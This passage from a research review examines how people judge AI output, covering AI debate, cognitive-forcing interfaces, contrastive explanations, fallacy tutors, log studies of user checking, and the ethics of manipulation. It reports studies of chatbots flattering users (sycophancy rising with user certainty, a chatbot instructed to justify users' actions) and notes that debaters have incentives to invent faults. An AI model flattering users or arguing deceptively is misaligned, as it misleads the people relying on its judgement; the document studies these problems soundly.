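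In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, expected the truth to have an advantage because they thought lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. But one debater always has to attack the right answer, and so has a reason to invent faults.

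Early results on debate were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't make people with limited time more accurate. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a story that the judge couldn't read, and found that debate helped both human and model judges answer questions about it. Training the debaters to be more persuasive helped further, which seems to contradict the other evidence on training for persuasion. The difference may be that each debater faced an opponent and the arguments consisted mainly of quotes checked against the story, as Kirchner and colleagues point out. Debaters could still choose quotes selectively, but they couldn't make them up.

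Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Some chose between two claims, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short statements, and chose again. Others had a single adviser, which argued for the right claim in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

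The numbers of people in this table are worked out from the percentages:

| What people had before their second choice | People | Right at first | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate (group discussion came later) | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate (discussion with two LLMs came later) | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The headline result is the 16-point gain in the top row, the only significant one in the table after correction for the number of tests. But that group started well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had just confused everyone into guessing. Its accuracy after the debate, 57.6%, is only 1.5 standard errors above that. The three debate groups combined provide stronger evidence, because their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which chance is unlikely to explain. Debate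 therefore seems to help, but by about 10 points instead of 16. Its lead over the single adviser is less certain, at about 1.6 standard errors.

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave a higher accuracy of 65.3%.

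Debate may help judges more on familiar topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about it with 70.1% accuracy after debates. LLMs playing such people reached 78.5%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, though, debates made some LLM judges more accurate and others less, so replacing the human judge with a model doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

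The single adviser in that experiment was also unusually bad, as it was right only half the time. If arguments for true and false claims are equally persuasive, such an adviser should leave accuracy unchanged, which is roughly what happened. Many people use chatbots for questions that the chatbots usually get right. Someone who followed an adviser that was right 70% of the time would have done better than any of the groups in the table, so debate makes most sense when nobody knows how far to trust a single answer.

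## Trials of interfaces meant to protect independent judgement

Critiques and debates give people more text to judge. Designers can also change when users see the AI's answer, address the mistake a user is likely to make, teach people to find flaws themselves, or reword what users type. Some of these changes helped people overrule the AI when it was wrong, and one made them better at a task when they worked without AI, but no trial described here clearly did both. Few of the trials measured whether people became more suspicious of good answers.

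### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrate, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one. People could catch the error by comparing the AI's list with the photograph, much as a reader can notice that an argument omits something.

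With the ordinary designs, people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made them click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose for themselves first and then decide whether to change their answer. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The first column of figures is estimated from the other two.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
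|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

The three forcing designs together more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, and reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did far better on the same meals. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't tell from this experiment whether making people wait works better than having them answer first.

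Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, apparently because people also made slightly less use of good advice. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is very rough, because the five-point loss is an estimate and may be due to chance. Forcing could also be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it often is in medicine.

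People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but not more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. The evidence for this is mostly correlational. People who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. On average, people liked the forcing designs only slightly less, and the difference wasn't significant.

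The researchers also warn that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy thinking hard, but this depends on how success is measured. When the AI was wrong, accuracy at choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the others. The gains in just picking the ingredient that the AI had overlooked were much closer, at 21 and 17 points. Forcing therefore seems to help both groups notice a mistake, even if people who enjoy thinking are better at working out what to do next.

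### When to give people a chatbot

Deciding at what stage of a long task people can use AI is a bigger change than delaying its advice by 30 seconds. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the water supply and offered to help deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay explaining their decision.

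Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a GPT-4o chatbot loaded with the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (out of 7), 30 minutes |
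|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People in a hurry did better when they had the chatbot from the start than when they had it at the end. The pattern reversed when people had plenty of time. No two groups' scores on the 30-minute essays differed significantly, but the two groups that started with the chatbot scored about 1.2 points lower on average than the two that started without it. This difference is roughly 2.8 standard errors, so the reversal is probably real.

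People who started without the chatbot wrote one-sided essays, which later access to it partly corrected. With 30 minutes and no chatbot at any point, people made about 5.1 arguments in total, with 4.4 more on one side than on the other. When the chatbot was available for the last third of the time, the imbalance was 3.4 out of 5.3. Eight people in that group argued only against the company's offer until they had the chatbot, then added about two arguments for the offer.

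Zhi and colleagues found no case in their checks where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so this experiment doesn't show whether thinking first helps people catch a chatbot's mistakes. The closest measure is how well people judged which documents to trust. Those who had 30 minutes and constant access to the chatbot judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for those without it. Even when a chatbot accurately repeats a pamphlet's claim, users may forget that the claim came from a pamphlet.

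### Explaining the user's likely mistake

An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive explanation gives reasons why that choice is better than another, ideally the one the user had in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that predicts the user's likely choice and explains how it differs from the AI's.

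The task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and inactive, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, while the AI suggests pilates. To find the relevant differences, the system calculates

$$\Delta = w \circ \big[g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - g(x, y_{\text{people}})\big]$$

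Here *g*(*x*, *y*) is a list of scores for how well exercise *y* suits person *x* in intensity, goals and preferences. The weights *w*, learned from an expert's choices, show how much each item matters, and ∘ multiplies the lists item by item. Positive items in Δ favour the AI's choice, negative ones favour the common choice, and the explanation leaves out items that are zero. According to Natalie's explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would also mention that pilates takes place indoors, which doesn't help someone decide between the two.

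The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 with one kind of help, and then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

| Help with the 14 questions | Right answers with help | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right answers afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
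| Contrast with the user's own choice, after deciding | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice got 47% right afterwards, significantly more than people who had seen ordinary explanations. The gain of eight percentage points is less than half a question on a five-question test, and people took the test right after the practice. When the system compared its suggestion with a randomly chosen exercise instead, people got 41% right. The gap between 41% and 47% suggests that anticipating the user's mistake helps, but it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

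Comparisons with the group that had no AI help are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who performed near chance with AI help but did not apply this rule to the group without AI, so weak performers probably lowered that group's average more than the other groups' averages.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance, possibly because of how the AI made its mistakes. When it was wrong, it suggested the wrong answer people were most likely to choose and compared it with a worse one. A reader could correctly conclude that the suggested exercise was better than the alternative and still choose wrongly, because another exercise was best. An explanation that includes the right answer among the alternatives might work better, as ChatGPT-5's comments on every option apparently did with the law-school questions.

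Deciding before seeing the explanation didn't reduce overreliance in this experiment either, though it had in the experiment with meals. The researchers suspect that the explanation was more persuasive because it argued directly against the person's own choice. People who decided first also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the contrast before deciding. When an AI answers an objection the user has, the user may learn from the answer, but may also be misled if the answer is bad.

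### Critical prompts beside the output

A system can also attach criticism to its own suggestions. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested such critiques, which they call "provocations", with 24 people who were choosing a shortlist, as employers do with job applicants. The AI suggested factors for ranking the options, and in one version each suggestion came with a critique of up to two sentences about its risks, biases or limits. For instance, if the AI suggested ranking applicants by years of experience, a provocation might warn that this disadvantages younger people.

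Provocations are the mildest kind of friction, because people can ignore them. Drosos and colleagues report that provocations prompted people to think critically about both the suggestions and their own reasoning. Their responses depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they felt responsible for the result and whether the criticism gave them something to act on. The study was small and mainly about people's experience, so it is better evidence about when people pay attention to criticism than about whether they make better decisions.

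Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, made such prompts compulsory and measured mistakes. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback on the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second group had to say how the result would differ if a step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

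People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The assumptions group also rejected the smallest share of good drafts, although the differences between groups in this share could be due to chance. Greater suspicion therefore doesn't seem to explain why this group accepted fewer flawed drafts. All four groups reported about the same mental workload.

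The paper's other analysis seems to contradict this. Using a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions exercise roughly halved the odds of a correct judgement compared with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, *p* = 0.002). But the model puts all four groups in the opposite order from the raw results. It also has people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, where they actually did worse. The simplest explanation, which someone with the data could check quickly, is that the model was predicting mistakes instead of correct judgements. In that case, the assumptions exercise roughly halved the odds of a mistake, and the evidence for it is stronger than the paper's conclusion suggests.

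The benefit, if it is real, makes sense because many flawed arguments depend on an unstated assumption. For example, a reader who writes down what the argument about the Equality Bill takes for granted has nearly found its flaw. "What if" questions, which ask what would happen if a step changed, make people think about the plan but don't necessarily make them question it. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful, another case in which people preferred the format that helped them less.

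A system can let users correct a model's assumptions instead of asking users to find them. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that shows a model's reasoning as a tree of short notes, which users can edit, delete or add to before the model answers. The prototype also pauses and prompts users for missing information, such as what kind of holiday they want. The 16 participants reported more control over the reasoning and more awareness of its assumptions than with an ordinary editable display. They also felt more confident in their decisions, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

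### Teaching people to find fallacies

Except for contrastive explanations, which left people with some skill afterwards, the designs described so far work only while people are using them. A tutor tries to teach a skill that people can use anywhere. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* presents LFTutor, an LLM that discusses a fallacious passage with a student who thinks the reasoning is sound.

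The tutor uses a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which divides an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant that links the two. Suppose someone says that a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. The claim is that the candidate is unfit, the scandals are the grounds, and the unstated warrant is that a friend's scandals show what the candidate is like. The flaw is in the warrant. The tutor looks at the student's latest reply and uses the first of these responses that applies:

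| If the student's reply... | The tutor... |
|---|---|
| asks what is wrong with the passage | explains the flaw |
| makes a claim without evidence | asks for evidence |
| gives evidence but doesn't link it to the claim | questions the hidden assumption |
| is a complete argument with a clear flaw | argues against it |

Another LLM then checks that the tutor's message follows the chosen approach and sends it back for rewriting if it doesn't.

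Most of the evidence comes from simulated students. GPT-4o played students who defended fallacious passages from US presidential debates, and a third LLM judged 1,000 conversations per tutor on eight common failings. LFTutor avoided these failings 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.2% for GPT-4o with a simple instruction to act as a tutor and 61.5% when the instruction also listed the failings. GPT-4o with the simple instruction kept its position in only 8.7% of conversations, compared with 87.9% for LFTutor. An ordinary chatbot that gives in to a confident student could make that student more confident in a fallacy.

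The test with people was much smaller. Twenty adults talked to LFTutor and to the simple tutor for five to ten rounds each, then rated them. They gave LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the simple tutor 3.35, and found LFTutor better at staying on topic and questioning their evidence. They used more varied tactics than the simulated students, were less consistent and sometimes appealed to emotion, so success with simulated students may not carry over to people. The paper's main text reports no test of whether anyone got better at spotting fallacies.

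Such a test would also need to include sound arguments. The tutor's firmness was a strength in these conversations because every passage contained a fallacy. A tutor that rarely backs down could talk a student out of a correct judgement if it mistook a sound argument for a fallacious one. Students who practise only on flawed passages may also start to see fallacies in sound arguments.

Chatbot companies have adopted some of the same teaching methods. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. All three are optional and use questions and hints to lead students towards an answer.

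Research prototypes give some idea of what such modes might achieve. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants studied an academic concept and solved a logic puzzle with one of four chatbots. One was an ordinary chatbot, one gave guided hints, one used contrasting answers, and one gave "future-self explanations", an idea from students who wanted to feel they were talking to a more knowledgeable version of themselves.

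People learned least with the ordinary chatbot but still felt they understood the material well. They learned most from guided hints, without a matching rise in frustration. The future-self explanations took more effort but brought people's sense of understanding closest to what they actually understood. With only about 21 people per chatbot, the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

Eleftheriou and colleagues tested their own prototype, so their results can't show how well the companies' modes work. A fair test of those modes would randomly assign people to a study mode or an ordinary chat and later have them judge new arguments, some flawed and some sound, without AI. The delay matters because early gains can disappear, as Jaidka and colleagues found.

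### Rewording what the user types

How users phrase their messages affects the quality of criticism they get from a chatbot. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how wording affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of engaging critically. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They then used an LLM to turn each question into ten statements that varied in certainty (such as "I believe" or "I am convinced"), in whether they were in the first person, and in whether they affirmed or denied the claim.

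GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the versions, and two LLMs scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24% of the scale). The models agreed more as the user sounded more certain. They also agreed more with views stated in the first person than with the same views attributed to "the user".

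Part of this gap is unsurprising, because a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with and so fewer opportunities to be sycophantic. But the finding still suggests that hiding the user's opinion from the model could reduce sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues tried this by having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it.

| What happened to the user's statement | Reduction in the odds of exceeding any given sycophancy score |
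|---|---|
| The model was told not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 62% |
| A separate model rewrote it, and the answering model saw only the question | 81% |

These percentages are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Rewriting worked best when the answering model wasn't given the original message, which would make sense if the model was responding to the user's apparent commitment. Telling a model not to be sycophantic leaves that commitment in the message.

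The summary on the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* page advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of saying "I believe X is true." The same advice probably applies to arguments. Someone who pastes in an article could ask "Does the conclusion follow?" instead of writing "I'm convinced by this," which invites agreement. But no users took part in the experiment, and its topics had no clearly correct answers, so it can't show that less agreement meant more accuracy. The institute also notes that validation is sometimes appropriate, such as when someone needs emotional support. A system that silently turned "I think I was right to leave" into a neutral question could give a balanced answer that felt cold.

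### Friction and use

The table compares the options that researchers tested with people and measured in enough detail. A dash means the trial did not report that result.

| Option | Catching the AI's mistakes | Wrongly rejecting good output | Time and effort | Acceptance | Skill without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Better than with plain explanations, worse than with no AI | Possibly slightly more often | Up to 30 seconds per answer | Seemed more complex | – |
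| Chatbot only at the end | – | – | No extra time, but poor essays in a hurry | – | – |
| Contrastive explanations | No better than with ordinary explanations | No clear change | No clear change | More sense of choice than with ordinary explanations | Better, right after practice |
| Questions about assumptions | Better than with "what if" questions | No clear change | No clear change | Seemed less helpful than "what if" questions | – |
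| Fallacy tutor | – | – | A conversation of 5–10 rounds | Seemed more helpful than a simple tutor | – |

Microsoft warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire but gives no examples. These trials contain a few. People with a tight deadline wrote their worst essays when they had to wait for the chatbot. "What if" questions may have led people to accept more flawed drafts than they would have with no questions. A contrastive explanation seems to have cancelled the usual benefit of deciding first. Two of these three designs worked better in other circumstances or in another form.

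Friction also doesn't help people who avoid it. If a company let users switch off the forcing designs from the experiment with meals and 60% did, average overreliance would be about 58% instead of 48%, assuming the users who kept them on were typical. They probably wouldn't be, because people who enjoy thinking hard seem more likely to leave such a feature on, and they may need it less. Study modes have the same weakness, since a student who just wants the answer can go back to the ordinary chat.

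Designers could save the friction for answers that are likely to be wrong or that matter a lot. Likely errors are hard to identify because a model's confidence only moderately predicts its mistakes. Importance is easier to judge, at least for the user. It was also one of the factors that affected how people responded to criticism in the study by Drosos and colleagues. Someone might welcome a prompt to look for hidden assumptions before signing a contract but find it a nuisance when choosing a film.

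## Chat logs, interviews and surveys of everyday use

In the experiments, researchers chose the questions and knew which answers were wrong, whereas everyday users ask their own questions and often nobody tells them whether the answers were right. Consistent with the laboratory findings, records of everyday use show that people question a chatbot less when it has made them a finished product, and report less critical thinking when they are confident in the AI. But these are correlations, and very little of the evidence is about flawed reasoning rather than false facts.

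### Finished products

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. The researchers list 24 behaviours that they regard as signs of safe and effective AI use, 11 of which are visible in a chat. For each conversation, a Claude model judged which of those 11 appeared at least once.

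In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less common some behaviours were in these conversations than in the rest.

| What the user did | Difference with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
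| Questioned the reasoning by asking for a rationale | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

People gave more instructions but did less visible checking. The drops in checking are unlikely to be due to chance, because even the smallest is at least two standard errors, however common the behaviour is.

Users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning as those who took the first answer and moved on. People refined their work more often in conversations that produced artifacts, so they should have questioned the reasoning about 9% more often in those conversations. Surprisingly, they questioned it less often.

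Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation, because conversations in which users refine answers also tend to show many of the other behaviours. But a longer conversation gives users more chances to ask a question, and the index records only whether they asked one at all. Questioning the reasoning is also one way of not accepting a first answer, so the measures of refining and questioning overlap. The results were similar on every day of the week and in six languages, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't show that a person would have labelled the conversations the same way.

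### Polish, checking elsewhere or different tasks

One of Anthropic's three explanations for the drop is that a polished product looks finished, so people see no need to question it. This would fit several experiments, such as the one in which coloured highlights made people accept more wrong answers. But artifacts differ from other answers in many ways besides polish.

Users may also check AI output outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Surveys suggest that such checking is common. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example against other websites.

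Other surveys seem to show the opposite. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The two figures may not conflict, because someone who checks one answer in five could truthfully say yes to both questions.

The third explanation is that people use artifacts for different tasks. Factual precision matters less when designing a web page than when analysing a legal question. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides some evidence that the task matters. The study covers 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.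 In 28.7% of those, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

Biswas and Lin then picked out the 10% of longer conversations in which users did this most. The group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task, possibly because faulty code often produces an error message and a faulty paragraph doesn't. Artifacts include both code and documents, so the mix of tasks could have raised or lowered Anthropic's result.

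A company could test the first explanation by showing the same output to some users in a finished layout and to others as plain text. It would also have to ask both groups what they checked elsewhere, because the logs don't record that.

### Hedges and sources in real conversations

Biswas and Lin also found that the style of an answer weakly predicted how the user replied. After adjusting for topic, length and model, the odds that the user asked for evidence instead of accepting the answer were 10% higher when the answer contained a hedge, and the odds that the user disputed it were 4% higher. Features of the answer predicted the user's reply with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. The topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59.

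Hedges had a much larger effect in the laboratory, where phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people accept far fewer wrong medical answers. This is compatible with the results from the logs, where a user who sees a hedge, searches the web and then carries on counts as having accepted the answer. Researchers also added the laboratory hedges at random, whereas a real chatbot may hedge more on some kinds of question than on others.

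The findings about sources are more worrying. In the experiment with the fictional LLM "Theta", links to real sources helped people reject wrong answers. In the logs, 31.9% of answers referred to some authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 31.9% is probably too high, because only two-thirds of the detected cases in a small check were genuine. The 1.3% may be too low, because some records don't preserve links that users saw on screen. Even so, many answers seem to mention evidence without giving the reader a way to inspect it.

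These records don't show whether an answer was right. Presumably some users were wrong to dispute an answer and others were right to accept one. It is therefore impossible to calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate, or to say whether 28.7% is too much or too little scrutiny. An LLM assigned the labels, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the cases it had labelled as checking or disputing, but nobody measured how many such cases it missed.

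### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Surveys can cover thinking that chat logs don't record. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

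Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. The table, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' model, shows how the odds of reporting it changed with each extra point of confidence.

| One point more confidence in... | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| the AI's ability to do the task | −50% |
| one's own ability to do the task | +30% |
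| one's ability to evaluate the output | +36% |

For someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 43%. Participants' general trust in AI made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for their confidence in it for the specific task. Whether they were creating something, looking for information or getting advice also made no significant difference. This is slight evidence against the idea that different tasks explain the drop in questioning with artifacts, although these three categories are very broad.

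Confidence in the AI may well make people less careful, as the experiments on reliance suggest. But people may also be more confident in the AI on easy tasks, which need less thought, or those who examined the output closely may have found mistakes and lost confidence as a result. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish causation. They also didn't measure whether the AI was right, so their analysis doesn't show whether the reduced thinking did any harm.

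People's reports of critical thinking don't measure how well they think. Participants counted improving a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email as critical thinking, as well as checking the output. The survey began with examples of critical thinking to help people recognise it, which may also have led more of them to report it. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) illustrates the gap between checking AI output and judging it well, as 91.6% of the university students in the study endorsed verifying output but they reported less improvement in evaluating its accuracy.

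The workers' reasons for not thinking critically may be more useful than the totals. Of the 319, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 considered the task trivial and 44 lacked time. One sales representative with a daily quota didn't have "much room to ponder over the result". Another 58 said they had trouble inspecting the output, sometimes because they didn't know the subject well enough. A question about a possible flaw would do little to help people who lack the time or knowledge to answer it.

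### Mistakes that evaluators missed

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked for mistakes that readers had overlooked. One member of the team collected answers from four chatbots, three evaluated them, and two analysts judged the same answers before reviewing the evaluators' comments. The first round had questions about real events, and the second had everyday problems such as a delayed bus. The third was mostly trick questions, such as one about a charter that doesn't exist. Evaluators rated the answers on several criteria in the first two rounds, but in the third they only had to say whether they noticed anything wrong.

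The evaluators tended to reward length and large numbers of references. One answer about the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was missing 48 sources. None of the evaluators mentioned this, and they gave it an average rating close to the maximum of 5.

Some of the mistakes they missed were flaws in reasoning:

- A user who wanted to see cherry blossom in Japan could travel only in mid-May. The chatbot suggested three blossom festivals outside those dates, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. All three evaluators rated the information as relevant.
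- A travel plan allowed spare time before departure but none between arriving and the start of a meeting.
- One paragraph argued for measures that would restrict freedom and privacy, then ended by promising not to sacrifice individual freedoms.

These resemble the missing steps and contradictions that Park and colleagues planted in their experiment, where many people also failed to report an error.

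In the third round, the evaluators reported problems in more than 55% of cases. All three noticed the error when one chatbot stated that UNESCO had adopted the non-existent charter in May 2025. Another chatbot correctly said that there was no such charter but then listed other changes UNESCO had made, and none of the evaluators objected. Oliveira and colleagues count this as a failure by the evaluators, but many users would find the extra information helpful.

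The paper concludes that fluent writing and citations hide errors. That is plausible, but the evaluators never saw a plainer version of the same answer, so the study can't separate the effect of style from how hard the mistake would be to spot in any style. The questions, the forms and the evaluators' tiredness also changed between rounds. All three evaluators belonged to the research team and reported an overwhelming workload. The study is a good source of realistic mistakes for future experiments, but it can't show how often ordinary users miss them.

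Asking ordinary users has a different problem, because they can only describe the mistakes they noticed. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 58% of those who had come across invented or false content said they recognized it by its poor quality, so well-written mistakes would be missing from their accounts.

### False facts and bad arguments

Most of this evidence is about facts. A majority of the people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues said that AI at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes things up, contradicts experts, makes typing errors or doesn't follow instructions. None of these is an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow. Biswas and Lin put requests for a source and requests for the grounds of a claim in the same category. Anthropic's measure of whether people question Claude's reasoning is more relevant, but someone who asks Claude for its rationale may just be curious. In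 the survey by Lee and colleagues, one currency trader evaluated whether the AI's ideas "flowed logically", but comparing information with outside sources was much more common (114 participants).

Comparing an answer with outside sources works well for catching false facts but poorly for catching bad arguments. For example, a search would confirm both premises and the conclusion of the argument that John Paul II was a pope because he lived in the Vatican. Someone who looked up every sentence might become more confident in the argument. Even if people check artifacts thoroughly outside the chat, they may still miss flaws in the reasoning.

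These studies also don't compare questions with statements, so they can't show whether AI-framed questioning works in everyday use. Researchers could start by having experts in logic mark the flawed and sound arguments in chatbot answers from conversations that people have already shared, then counting how often users objected to each kind. That would give a hit rate and a false alarm rate for everyday use, although it would miss objections that users didn't voice.

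## Moral arguments and rules on manipulation and user autonomy

A designer who knows how wording affects people's judgement can use that knowledge to help them or to steer them. Whether steering counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. Philosophers disagree about the definition, but most contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction but acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to tell from legitimate influence.

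### Three questions about one argument

Suppose a town installs speed cameras, crashes fall the next year, and a councillor concludes that the cameras made the roads safer. In fact, crashes fell just as much on roads without cameras. An AI could ask someone reading the councillor's argument any of these questions:

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Open | Does the conclusion follow? |
| Hint | Could crashes have fallen for some other reason? |
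| False assumption | Why did crashes fall only on the roads with cameras? |

The last question hides the flaw because it prompts the reader to explain something that didn't happen. A reader who answers that drivers slow down when they see a camera now has a better reason to believe the councillor than the one the councillor gave.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, and describes online manipulation as using technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The false assumption in the open question isn't hidden, but it influences only readers who don't notice that it is false.

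AI-framed questioning is harder to classify. Readers can see the question, but the method deliberately leaves out the system's verdict. If readers accept questions more readily because the objection feels like their own, the method works partly because they don't realise how far the AI has led them. Adding "the system considers this argument flawed" would remove the concealment, but the system would then be stating its verdict.

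The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though everyone can see them. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't even hide the intention behind it, which some philosophers say a manipulator must do. Telling people about an influence may not protect them from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as justified. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them.

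According to a second account, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages but none of the three questions, since a reader has to think to answer any of them. A looser version that covers every non-rational influence would count graphic smoking warnings and dressing smartly for an interview as manipulation. The philosopher Massimo Renzo's version fits the false assumption better. He argues that manipulators use people's ability to reason to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. On this view, a reader who tries hard to answer the question about cameras may be less safe than one who skims past it.

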